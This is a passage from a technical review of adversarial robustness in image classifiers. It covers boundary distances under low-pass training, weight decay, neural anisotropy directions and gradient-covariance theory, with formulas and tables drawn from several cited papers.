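| Original | ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% |
| Original | DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% |
| Low-pass | VGG-19 | 85.16% | 84.81% |
| Low-pass | ResNet-18 | 85.47% | 84.77% |
| Low-pass | DenseNet-121 | 89.67% | 88.51% |

The networks trained on low-pass images classified the originals just as well, although their training data contained no high frequencies. A DenseNet-121 trained on the originals misclassified almost three-quarters of the low-pass images. High frequencies added about three percentage points to its accuracy but made it dependent on a part of the image that people hardly notice.

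After training on low-pass images, the median distance to the boundary at the highest frequencies rose accordingly, from at most about 5 for the original network to about 200. But for one image in twenty, the distance in the highest-frequency block was still 5.05 or less. An attacker would look for these images, which the median does not reveal.

*Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a shorter account of the same experiments, gives the average distance between an original test image and its low-pass version as 0.025. That cannot be the Euclidean length of the whole change, because even attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, which choose the worst direction, typically need a length of about 0.3 to cause an error. If 0.025 is instead the typical change to a single pixel value, the total length is about 1.4, which is long enough to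 explain the errors.

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar result with a different network and measure. They added single wave patterns to CIFAR-10 images and counted the errors this caused. The more high frequencies they removed from the training images, the less the network responded to high-frequency waves. Attacks on such a network concentrated on low frequencies.

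This shift limits how much protection the invariance can give, because attacks can still use the directions in which the boundary remains close. Bernhard and colleagues also trained networks on full images with an added penalty that kept the output for each image close to the output for its low-pass version. Under sup-norm attacks of size 0.03, the CIFAR-10 network had no robustness, while one trained on photographs of house numbers, where the useful information is mostly at low frequencies, kept an accuracy of 41%.

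### Unused does not mean uninformative

A large boundary distance along a direction is poor evidence that the direction lacks information. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest 14 by 14 frequencies from MNIST and trained a ResNet-18 on what was left. It correctly classified 98.71% of test digits filtered the same way, so the higher frequencies carry almost everything needed to identify a digit. Yet networks trained on unfiltered MNIST have their largest boundary distances along these frequencies, and a ResNet-18 trained this way classified only 15.73% of the filtered digits correctly.

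High frequencies in MNIST are thus discriminative but unused. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote, but it conflicts with their broader claim that networks are invariant only to non-discriminative directions. A small distance to the boundary along a direction is good evidence that the network uses that direction, while a large distance is evidence only that the network does not use it, since the direction may still be discriminative.

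The experiment also produced a weaker invariance than the low-pass one. Distances to the boundary rose only to around 5 at the deleted low frequencies of MNIST, compared with 200 at the deleted high frequencies of CIFAR-10. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the datasets and networks differ, but the gap is consistent with the incomplete reversal after swapping frequencies.

Networks can also lose and regain boundaries during training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of low-pass CIFAR-10 images and images containing only the highest quarter of the frequencies, then on low-pass images alone, and then on the mixture again.

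| Stage | Accuracy on low-pass images | Accuracy on highest-frequency images |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 86.59% | 57.29% |
| 30 more passes, low-pass only | 87.81% | 10.01% |
| 30 more passes, mixture again | 86.1% | 59.11% |

In the middle stage, accuracy on the highest-frequency images fell to chance, and the boundary at high frequencies moved far away. The network could have kept its old high-frequency boundaries without losing accuracy on the low-pass data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the boundary as elastic, meaning that it stays in place only while the training data contains the features that hold it there.

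### A jump between two solutions

In another artificial dataset, two directions each separated the classes perfectly. Along the first, the classes lay on opposite sides of zero, at a small distance $\epsilon$. Along the second, they alternated in stripes, with points of opposite classes 10 units apart. The remaining 98 directions contained noise with standard deviation 1.

When $\epsilon$ was below 0.2, the trained network was almost invariant to the first direction and drew a separate boundary between each pair of stripes. Above 0.5, it separated the classes with a single boundary across the first direction and hardly responded to the second. The change was abrupt, and other random seeds gave the same result. Test accuracy was 100% both before and after the change.

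The new solution is simpler but far less robust. A boundary midway between two stripes is 5 units from the nearest points. With ordinary training, the network switches at $\epsilon = 0.5$, and the points are then at most about 0.5 from the boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest the network switches because training tends to connect points of the same class by straight paths within one region, which the first direction allows once the gap is wide enough. They did not test this explanation separately.

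This is also the one experiment that clearly separates variance from information, and it shows that neither alone determines which directions a network uses. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the variance along the first direction is at most 0.25, compared with 1 along each noise direction and about 1,200 along the striped one. The network still placed its boundary across the first direction. At $\epsilon$ below 0.2, the network ignored that direction, even though the direction still separated the classes.

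Weight decay did not help. With a coefficient of 0.001 and $\epsilon$ below 0.5, training failed and accuracy on the training data stayed at 50%.

### Adversarial training and high frequencies

Adversarial training increased the boundary distance at all frequencies, but by far the most at high ones. The table gives approximate values for the largest median distance, again read from the scales of the published plots. The last column is the greatest possible distance between two images with pixel values from 0 to 1.

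| Dataset and network | Clean training | Adversarial training | Greatest distance between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 50 | 200 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 5 | 75 | 55 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15 | 3,000 | 388 |

The perturbations used in training were tiny by comparison, with Euclidean lengths of at most 2, 1 and 3. On CIFAR-10, they were mainly along low-frequency directions and had hardly any high-frequency content at any stage of training, but the boundary receded most along high-frequency directions perpendicular to the low-frequency ones. Both patterns reversed on frequency-swapped images.

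Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare this with the jump in the artificial data, where moving the training points slightly along one direction changed the boundary along another. In their view, adversarial training hides some features from the network, which then stops using them. This is hard to reconcile with Haldar and colleagues' proposal that adversarial training works by adding variance along low-variance directions, because on CIFAR-10 those directions are mostly high-frequency and the perturbations added little variance there.

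*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) supports the same conclusion with accuracy measurements on filtered photographs of everyday objects, counting only photographs that each network had classified correctly before filtering. With only low frequencies left, an ordinary network classified 15.8% correctly and an adversarially trained one 71.1%. With only high frequencies left, the figures were 16.5% and 3.6%.

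Changing a few training images is enough to move the boundary near them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and chose 100 training images at random. They replaced each with its adversarial version, kept the correct label, and continued training on the whole set. Accuracy stayed at 90%, but near the altered images the boundary moved far away along the original adversarial direction. Near 1,000 unaltered images, it changed much less. Robustness gained at one image therefore did not spread far to others, which may be why adversarial training has to attack every image.

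### Learned invariance and untrained weights

These results seem to conflict with the theorems of Melamed and colleagues, in which a network stays sensitive to directions missing from its training data because its weights along those directions keep their random initial values. The training data in the low-pass experiment lacked 2,304 directions, yet the networks became nearly invariant to them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues left open how such a small change to the images could have such a large effect on the boundary.

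The results on the first artificial dataset don't conflict with the theorems, which apply only to directions in which the data has no variance. The dataset's 99 uninformative directions each had a variance of 1, so every weight received a gradient and training could replace the random initial values.

The low-pass images do meet the condition of zero variance, but their training included weight decay, with a coefficient of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. The published settings allow an estimate of its effect, which neither group of authors gives. Batches of 128 from 50,000 images make 391 steps per pass, or 19,550 steps in 50 passes. The step size rose to 0.21 and fell again, so it averaged about 0.105. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies the total effect of each gradient by $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and this includes the gradient of the weight decay penalty. A weight that receives no other gradient therefore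 shrinks to a fraction

$$e^{-19{,}550 \,\times\, 0.105 \,\times\, 10 \,\times\, 0.0005} = e^{-10.26} \approx 0.00004$$

of its initial value. Without momentum the fraction would be about 0.36. On this estimate, weight decay removed practically all of any untrained component before anyone measured the boundary.

The estimate leaves out two features of the actual networks. DenseNet-121 has normalization layers, which cancel changes in the overall size of the weights before them, so only the size of the untrained component relative to the trained ones matters. It also shares weights between positions in the image, so its filters may have no untrained component even though the images leave most input directions unused. For example, a symmetric filter with three weights $(a, b, a)$ responds to a wave of frequency $\theta$ in proportion to $b + 2a\cos\theta$, so training that fixes its response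 at two low frequencies also fixes its response at every high frequency.

The measurements suggest that weight sharing matters. If an untrained component were the only source of sensitivity and had shrunk to 0.00004 of its initial size, a boundary that started 1 unit away would have ended up about 25,000 units away. The measured median distance was near 200, and one image in twenty had a distance of about 5. Some of the sensitivity must therefore have come from weights that training changed.

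Weight decay alone also appears too slow to explain how quickly the network lost its high-frequency boundaries. In the middle stage of the three-stage experiment, the step size fell from 0.05 to zero over 30 passes. With the same batch size, momentum and weight decay as before, a component that received no gradient would have kept about 23% of its value, moving the boundary roughly four times farther away. But on the published plots, the distance at high frequencies rose from at most about 15 to about 200. Gradients from the low-pass images probably caused much of this increase by changing the shared filters and the later layers.

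The border weights in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) are a simpler case, because the model is logistic regression, which has neither normalization nor shared weights. Weight decay left a noisy border, three to five pixels wide, where the weights were close to but not exactly zero. The paper suggests cutting the connections to those pixels to make the model more robust.

### Weight decay in several layers

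Weight decay can do more than erase initial values. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, showed that in a convolutional network without nonlinearities, it favours responses to a few frequencies, and more strongly the more layers there are. In the simplest case, with one channel, one output and squared loss, weight decay with coefficient $\mu$ on $L$ layers is equivalent to choosing the network's overall weight $v_j$ on each frequency $j$ to minimize

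$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\Big(y_n - \sum_j v_j \hat x_{nj}\Big)^2 + \mu L \sum_j |v_j|^{2/L}$$

where $\hat x_{nj}$ is the amount of frequency $j$ in image $n$. With one layer, this is ridge regression. With two, the penalty is proportional to the absolute value of each weight, which can make weights exactly zero. Suppose that the frequencies are uncorrelated, that $\mu = 0.001$, and that the best weight without a penalty is 1 on every frequency. The resulting weights are:

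| Variance at the frequency | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0 |

In the two-layer case, a frequency keeps some weight only if its covariance with the label, which equals its variance times its best weight, exceeds $\mu$. For two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1, this covariance is half the gap between the class means. The gap is small if the images hardly vary at that frequency or if their variation there is unrelated to the label. In this model, weight decay therefore produces invariance to both kinds of direction, and even to weakly informative ones such as the one with the small gap in the two-feature dataset. However, the model covers only linear use of a frequency, so it would not capture information arranged in stripes.

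### The experiment that would decide

The two explanations predict different boundary distances for a network trained on low-pass images without weight decay. If weight decay removes the sensitivity, the boundary at the missing frequencies should be much closer without it, and closer still with larger initial weights. If shared filters produce the invariance, the boundary should stay far away in a convolutional network whatever the weight decay and initial scale, but not in a fully connected one. An experiment to decide between them would vary weight decay, initial scale and architecture, leave out normalization layers, train every network to the same loss, and measure boundary distance at the missing frequencies.

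Existing work covers only parts of this design. Melamed and colleagues varied the initial scale in fully connected networks trained on digits and found that it mattered but tested weight decay only on small artificial problems. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained convolutional networks on low-pass photographs but did not compare different amounts of weight decay.

Godfrey and colleagues trained nonlinear convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images with the low frequencies removed and varied the weight decay. Stronger weight decay made the networks' sensitivity follow the frequencies in the training data more closely, as their theory predicts. Some sensitivity to the missing low frequencies remained, and the initial weights did not explain it. These results support a role for weight decay but suggest that untrained weights are not the main source of the remaining sensitivity in convolutional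 networks.

Godfrey and colleagues recorded the average size of the gradient along each wave pattern, then rescaled every network's curve to the same total. The curves show how each network's sensitivity is distributed among frequencies, but not whether weight decay made the network less sensitive overall or how far away the boundary was. No one appears to have published the full comparison with boundary distances.

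## Directions an architecture prefers

Swapping low and high frequencies in training images only partly reversed the pattern of boundary distances, which suggested that the architecture itself favours certain directions. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) showed that common image networks learn far more easily from some input directions than from others. It defined an architecture's neural anisotropy directions (NADs) as the input directions ranked by how readily the architecture separates data along them, and gave a way to compute them before training.

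Their paper and its follow-ups measure generalization, meaning accuracy on new inputs. They do not measure adversarial robustness, apart from one analysis of how decision boundaries tilt, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

### One informative direction at a time

To isolate the effect of the architecture, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a family of datasets, one for each unit vector $v$. Each input is

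$$x = \epsilon\, y\, v + w$$

where the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $w$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ along every direction perpendicular to $v$ and none along $v$. The position along $v$ is therefore always $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ and gives away the label.

The inputs were greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$ in the main experiment. The variance is 1 along $v$ and 9 along each of the other 1,023 directions, so $v$, the only discriminative direction, also has the lowest variance. The noise in a typical image has a length of about 96, compared with 1 for the signal.

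This is an easy problem for a linear classifier. The label is an exact linear function of the input, and 10,000 training images in 1,024 dimensions are more than enough for least squares to recover $v$. Logistic regression classified new images perfectly for every $v$ and every noise level tested.

The convolutional networks LeNet, VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 did much worse. When $v$ was set to different Fourier wave patterns, they generalized for some and failed for others. All except LeNet still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, so where these three failed, they must have fitted the labels using accidental differences in the noise. Training used no weight decay, so it did not contribute to these results.

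The failures depended on noise and the amount of training data. Without noise, only LeNet still failed, and only for a few waves. With a little noise, the networks took much longer to learn some waves than others. Given enough training images, ResNet-18 generalized perfectly in every direction tested.

When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the waves with random directions, accuracy was about the same for most directions. Boundary distances are also similar for most random directions. Removing the pooling layers made accuracy nearly equal across wave frequencies. It also gave the networks more weights, so excessive size cannot explain why the networks with pooling had failed.

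### How pooling favours some waves

A pooling layer shrinks an image, for example by replacing each block of pixels with its average. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analysed a one-dimensional version that smooths a row of $D$ pixels and then keeps every $S$-th value. Waves that have the same values at the kept pixels become indistinguishable, even if they differ in between. This effect is called aliasing. For example, if only every fourth pixel is kept, a wave that repeats every four pixels looks constant.

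Let $\hat m[\ell]$ be the fraction of wave $\ell$ that survives the smoothing, and let $M = D/S$ be the number of values kept. Pooling merges wave $\ell$ with waves $\ell + M$, $\ell + 2M$ and so on. If wave $\ell$ carries the label, the other $S - 1$ waves add noise to it. When pooling acts directly on the input, the best accuracy that any classifier can reach afterwards is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\epsilon}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{|\hat m[\ell]|}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{S-1}|\hat m[\ell + kM]|^2}}\right)$$

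where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. (The published formula has an extra factor of $\sqrt S/2$, which equals 1 for the value $S = 4$ in the paper's example.) For averages over four pixels, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, the formula gives:

| Length of the wave | Fraction surviving the smoothing | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 100% |
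| 32 pixels | 0.98 | 98% |
| 16 pixels | 0.91 | 84% |
| 8 pixels | 0.65 | 66% |
| 4 pixels | 0 | 50% |
| 2.7 pixels | 0.27 | 55% |
| 2 pixels | 0 | 50% |

Convolutional layers before the pooling can prevent this loss by filtering out every wave except the informative one. But gradient descent has to find that filter, and pooling slows the search. To show this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues studied a simplified network in which a learned factor $\phi[\ell]$ multiplies each wave before pooling. Changing $\phi[\ell]$ affects the output in proportion to $\hat m[\ell]$, so the curvature of the squared loss along $\phi[\ell]$ is proportional to $\hat m[\ell]^2$ times the variance of the data along that wave.

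The wave with the largest curvature limits the step size, as the highest-variance component does in linear regression. The speed of learning then depends on the ratio between the curvature due to the signal and the largest curvature due to noise:

$$\zeta(\ell) = \frac{\epsilon^2\, \hat m[\ell]^2}{\sigma^2 \max_t \hat m[t]^2}$$

For the pooling layer in the table, this ratio is 0.11 for a constant signal, 0.05 for a wave of 8 pixels and 0.008 for a wave of 2.7 pixels. The network is slow to learn a wave that the architecture weakens for the same reason that it is slow to learn a low-variance direction, and the two effects multiply.

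### Computing the directions without training

Training a network on a separate dataset for each of thousands of directions would be very slow. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead measured how strongly untrained networks respond to each direction. To give two inputs $x$ and $x + v$ different labels, a network needs clearly different outputs for them, and the difference is approximately $v \cdot \nabla_x f(x)$. The average square of this number over random weights $\theta$ is $v^\top G v$, where

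$$G = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x f_\theta(x)\, \nabla_x f_\theta(x)^\top\big]$$

is the gradient covariance. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $v^\top G v/\eta$ of random networks have a squared response of $\eta$ or more. If $v^\top G v$ is small, few settings of the weights separate the two inputs, and training has to move further to find one. This argument rests on upper bounds, so it motivates the method but does not prove that it ranks directions correctly.

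The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose any input $x$.
2. Draw random weights from the architecture's usual initialization and compute the gradient of the output with respect to $x$.
3. Repeat this for many draws and average the outer products of the gradients.
4. Compute the eigenvectors of the average and rank them from largest eigenvalue to smallest.

The method needs no training data. Exact gradients did not give meaningful results for the convolutional networks, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had to estimate the gradients by raising and lowering each pixel by 100, far beyond its normal range. They did not explain why exact gradients failed and left the question for future research.

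Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. The input has three pixels. A filter with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ is applied to pixels 1 and 2, then to pixels 2 and 3, and a pooling layer averages the two results:

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\big(\theta_1 x_1 + (\theta_1 + \theta_2)\, x_2 + \theta_2 x_3\big)$$

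If the weights are independent with mean zero and equal variance, the gradient covariance is proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Direction (not scaled to length 1) | Eigenvalue | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 3 | Brightens all three pixels |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | Darkens the left, brightens the right |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0 | Alternates from pixel to pixel |

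Moving the input along the last direction adds $\theta_1 - (\theta_1 + \theta_2) + \theta_2 = 0$ to the sum whatever the weights are, so training cannot make this network sensitive to that direction.

Other architectures have no preferred directions. Movahedi and colleagues proved that $G$ is a multiple of the identity matrix for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without pooling layers or skip connections (links that let a signal bypass some layers). An estimate of $G$ can still show false preferences. If all true eigenvalues equal 1, the eigenvalues estimated from 10,000 normally distributed gradients in 1,024 dimensions range from about 0.46 to 1.74.

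The NADs of real convolutional networks are more complicated than single frequencies ordered from low to high. Those of ResNet-18, for example, combine many regularly spaced frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated their first experiment with $v$ set to each NAD, accuracy fell steadily with NAD rank, although it had not fallen steadily with frequency. It fell earliest and furthest for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the networks that do best on photographs. A fully connected network, by contrast, generalized perfectly for all its NADs.

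### Signals hidden in photographs

To test whether NADs matter for real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added a signal that reveals the label to every CIFAR-10 training image. They replaced each image's component along a chosen direction with +0.05 or −0.05, depending on its class. Two NADs of neighbouring rank, each applied to the three colour channels, gave enough combinations of direction and sign for all ten classes. The researchers then trained a ResNet-18 on the altered images and tested it on images without the signal.

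When the signal lay along the first NADs, test accuracy was very low because the network had learned to rely on the signal and did not use most of the photographs' content. When the signal lay along the last NADs, the network classified ordinary photographs almost as well as if it had been trained without the signal. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training finds the solution that separates the classes using the earliest NADs possible.

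A network that adopts such a signal should be vulnerable to small perturbations, though the experiment did not test this. Two classes that share a direction differ by only 0.1 along it, so a perturbation of that length along the direction gives an image the other class's signal. Whether the network has this weakness depends on the signal's position in the NAD ranking.

In another experiment, they reversed the order of the NADs in every image. An image's position along the first NAD became its position along the last, and so on. This rotates the input space, possibly with a reflection, so it preserves all distances and information. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower than on ordinary CIFAR-10.

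This result fits the idea that convolutional networks do well on photographs because their preferred directions match the informative ones. But reversing the order can also scramble the local patterns that convolutional filters detect, which alone would reduce accuracy. A random rotation would have been a useful comparison. The effect of a mismatch also varies by task, since LeNet remained accurate on digits with swapped frequencies.

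### How sensitivity changes during training

A flat boundary could separate the classes in the datasets described so far. Movahedi and colleagues tested a dataset that needs a curved boundary. Its two classes form concentric circles in a plane, and all other directions contain random noise. A fully connected network learned to separate the circles however the plane was oriented, but a ResNet-18 rarely did so when the orientation was random.

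A further experiment compared two planes that shared one axis, along which the ResNet-18's gradient covariance was large. When the covariance was also large along the plane's other axis, the network learned a circular boundary every time. When it was small along the other axis, the network did not use the information there, fitted the training labels with noise from other directions, and failed on new inputs.

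To explain such failures, Movahedi and colleagues studied how the gradient covariance changes during training. The idea is easiest to see in a network whose output is linear both in its input and in its weights, like the one with three pixels. Its input gradient can be written as $B\theta$, where the fixed matrix $B$ describes the architecture. If the initial weights have mean zero and variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, then $G = \sigma_\theta^2 BB^\top$. Under squared loss, the weights start to change at the rate

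$$\dot\theta = -\sum_i B^\top x_i\,(x_i^\top B\theta - y_i)$$

Multiplying by $B$ gives the change in the input gradient. The labels drop out of the average change in $G$, because the initial weights have mean zero, and the result is

$$\dot G = -\frac{2}{\sigma_\theta^2}\; G\,S\,G, \qquad S = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

For inputs with mean zero, $S$ is the data covariance times the number of inputs. The size of the change along a direction $v$ is proportional to $\sum_i (x_i \cdot Gv)^2$, so it is zero exactly when $Gv$ is perpendicular to every training input.

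In the three-pixel network, suppose the left pixel varies and the other two are always black. For the middle pixel, $Gv$ is proportional to $(1, 2, 1)$, which overlaps with the data. Training therefore changes the network's sensitivity to the middle pixel, even though that pixel never varies, because the filter applies $\theta_1$ to both the left and middle pixels. For the right pixel, $Gv$ is proportional to $(0, 1, 1)$, which does not overlap with the data. The network's sensitivity to the right pixel depends only on $\theta_2$, which receives no gradient and keeps its random initial value.

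Because of the minus sign, the average squared sensitivity falls at first, as training begins to erase the random initialization. It soon rises, as growth towards the useful values outweighs this effect. For a weight with an initial variance of 1/784 and a target of 1, the fall ends once training has closed about 0.1% of the gap to the target. The later growth has the same limits, because every update to the input gradient is $BB^\top$ times a weighted sum of training inputs.

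### Why some directions stay near their starting value

If the principal components of the data are also eigenvectors of $BB^\top$, the formula from linear regression needs only one change. Let $b$ be the eigenvalue of $BB^\top$ along a direction, which can be called the architecture's gain, and $\lambda$ the variance of the data along it. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$ on the average squared loss, a fraction $(1 - \eta b\lambda)^t$ of the initial error in the sensitivity remains. With $\eta = 1$, 1,000 steps and initial weights of variance 1, this gives:

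| Gain of the architecture | Variance of the data | Typical sensitivity at the start | Part of the gap to the best value closed | Random sensitivity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.009 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001% | 0.01 |

Sensitivity thus stays near its starting value along directions where the data or the architecture contributes almost nothing. Robustness along these directions therefore depends on the starting value. In the second row, the network starts out sensitive and training on the data doesn't reduce that sensitivity, as in Melamed and colleagues' theorems about fully connected networks. In the last two rows, the network starts out nearly invariant and remains so. In the third row this happens even if the direction contains information about the label, so the network may be robust along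 it only because it fails to use that information.

This suggests another comparison that could help explain why networks trained on low-pass images became nearly invariant to the missing high frequencies. If pooling is responsible, the invariance should weaken in a convolutional network that still shares filters but has no pooling.

Movahedi and colleagues proved versions of the formula for two kinds of network trained with squared loss. For a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer, the initial change in $G$ becomes proportional to $S$ as the width and the input dimension grow. This matches the formula because $G$ is a multiple of the identity in this case. For a linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and average pooling over the whole image, the change becomes proportional to $GSG$ as the width grows. They conjecture that the change is close to $GSG$ in every architecture.

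To test this, they trained networks to tell animals from other objects in CIFAR-10 and tracked the cosine similarity between the matrices $G$ and $GSG$. The similarity rose early in training for a fully connected network, LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. It also rose for LeNet, ResNet-18 and other networks trained on random labels, which supports the prediction that the early change does not depend on the labels. But the initial fall that the theorems describe would lower this similarity, so the rise must come mainly from the growth that follows.

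### The geometric invariance hypothesis

Movahedi and colleagues propose that the restriction lasts throughout training. Their geometric invariance hypothesis states that a network's sensitivity changes only in directions where its initial gradient covariance is large. They add that the invariance is a matter of degree, because the covariance eigenvalues of real networks shrink gradually and need not reach zero.

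As a test, they trained networks on random inputs with random labels. In one dataset, the inputs varied most in the directions where the architecture's gradient covariance was largest. In another, the eigenvalues were assigned in reverse order, so the inputs varied most in the directions where it was smallest. The gradient covariance changed much less on the second dataset.

This restriction weakened with longer training. When the researchers gave a ResNet-18 more training examples but kept the batch size fixed, it took more steps and fitted the reversed data increasingly well. When they enlarged the batches to keep the number of steps constant, the network again had difficulty fitting the data. They concluded that a network that has moved far from its initial weights no longer follows its initial preferences on the training data. On test data, the preferences persisted at all learning rates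 from 0.001 to 1.

They also relabelled CIFAR-10 images by their position along one chosen direction. The labelling rule used a threshold, the square of the position or a sine wave. All networks reached 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy fell as the chosen direction moved down the ranking of the eigenvectors of $GSG$, more sharply for the more complicated rules.

Added noise, rather than the architecture, may explain part of that decline. Movahedi and colleagues added noise with 0.2 times the variance of the pixel values before computing the labels. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.11 along every direction, roughly twice that of an average low-variance component. If the test labels contained the same noise, even the best classifier could predict only about 65% of the threshold labels along such a component.

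A further experiment avoids this problem by using artificial inputs that vary about equally in every direction, so it gives better evidence that the architecture matters. On these inputs, the fully connected network was equally accurate for all choices of direction, while LeNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer still did worse along directions with small eigenvalues of $G$.

The gradient covariance was also somewhat useful for selecting data. Movahedi and colleagues scored each CIFAR-10 training image by how well it aligned with $G$ and discarded the lowest-scoring half. A ResNet-18 trained on the rest reached 73.2% test accuracy, compared with 71.8% after discarding half the images at random. The improvement was modest, but the score used neither labels nor a trained network.

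The theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer at the start of training. The experiments used small images and networks of at most a few million weights, and most left out normalization layers, which make the gradient covariance depend on the data. Movahedi and colleagues make no claims about large datasets or foundation models.

### Two sources of the same label

A dataset is underspecified if very different classifiers fit it equally well. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) built such datasets by giving each image two channels, both of which revealed the label. Along the informative direction, the classes lay at +1 and −1 in the first channel and at +0.5 and −0.5 in the second. All other directions contained noise with standard deviation 1.

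The most robust boundary uses both channels, with twice as much weight on the first. Within the plane of the two informative directions, it is 1.12 units from the class centres. A boundary that uses only the first channel is 1 unit away, and one that uses only the second is 0.5 away.

A ResNet-18 learned a boundary close to the most robust one when both informative directions were among its first NADs. For many other pairs of directions, it used only the channel whose direction ranked higher, even when the other channel had the wider gap. Rotating the data can therefore halve the boundary distance in this plane without changing the information available. A fully connected network put most of its weight on the first channel regardless of the rotation.

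This comparison of boundaries is the closest that work on NADs comes to measuring robustness. It covers only two of the 2,048 directions, and an attacker could also use any weight the network puts on the noise.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then replaced one of the channels with photographs. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and added a fourth channel in which a single direction indicated the group. A fully connected network always used the added channel, where a flat boundary is enough to separate the groups. LeNet and ResNet-18 used it only when the informative direction was among their first NADs. Otherwise they used only the photographs, although this required a more complicated boundary and gave lower test accuracy.

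Movahedi and colleagues trained convolutional networks on artificial data in which the label could be predicted from either a single direction or a pair of concentric circles. The networks relied on the single direction when its eigenvalue was large, and came to rely on the circles as the eigenvalue shrank. This contradicts the simplicity bias hypothesis, a common view that networks always learn the simplest boundary that fits the data. A solution that looks simple to a person may be hard for a given architecture to reach.

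### Kernels and generative models

The neural tangent kernel also describes these preferences. The kernel $K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$ measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$. A very wide network whose weights barely move during training behaves like a predictor built from this kernel, and learns fastest along the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. According to Movahedi and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard connected the NADs to these eigenfunctions for linear tasks.

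The connection is exact for the linear network above. Its output is $x^\top B\theta$, so the kernel is $x^\top BB^\top x'$, which equals $x^\top G x'$ divided by the variance of the initial weights. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the kernel's eigenfunctions are the input's coordinates along the NADs, ranked in the same order.

Generative models also have preferred directions. A score-based model produces images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. It learns the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. In *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026) averaged the outer product of such a network's output with itself over random weights. They then trained models on data that varied along only one eigenvector of this average, and the models reproduced the data best along the eigenvectors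 with the smallest eigenvalues, whereas classifiers do best along those with the largest.

For a linear model, Floros and colleagues traced this to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Near the best solution, the variance of the training steps along each direction is proportional to that direction's eigenvalue, so the weights fluctuate less along directions with small eigenvalues. The effect also appeared with real images. A convolutional model trained on MNIST often produced images with no digit. When Floros and colleagues rotated the training data so that its highest-variance directions matched the smallest eigenvalues, the samples improved considerably. They also found consistent improvements on CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces.

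The two rankings are not directly comparable, because one describes how a classifier responds to its input and the other describes what a generative model outputs. Floros and colleagues left the contrast for future work. They measured how closely the generated images matched the data distribution, not robustness to attacks.

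## Which directions attacks use

The training data, architecture and initial weights together determine how steeply a network's output changes along each input direction, and the shortest adversarial perturbation follows the steepest direction. If the output changes steeply only along directions that help separate the classes, the shortest perturbations should lie along the directions the classifier uses. If it also changes steeply along directions that lead away from the data, short perturbations should also exist off the data manifold. Experiments have confirmed both predictions, partly because different experiments define the data's directions differently.

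### Directions that decide the class

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) tested the first prediction on convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. For each class, they moved images to the decision boundary, measured how sharply the boundary curved in each direction, and averaged the results over many images. They used curvature as a sign of sensitivity. The class score changed steeply over long distances along strongly curved directions and hardly changed along flat ones.

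Moving images of all kinds along a curved direction pushed them into one class or out of it. Adding a faint pattern of diamond-shaped stripes made one CIFAR-10 network classify a deer as a frog, and the pattern had much the same effect on other images. Melamed and colleagues later proved that some two-layer networks have a single direction that can flip any input's label.

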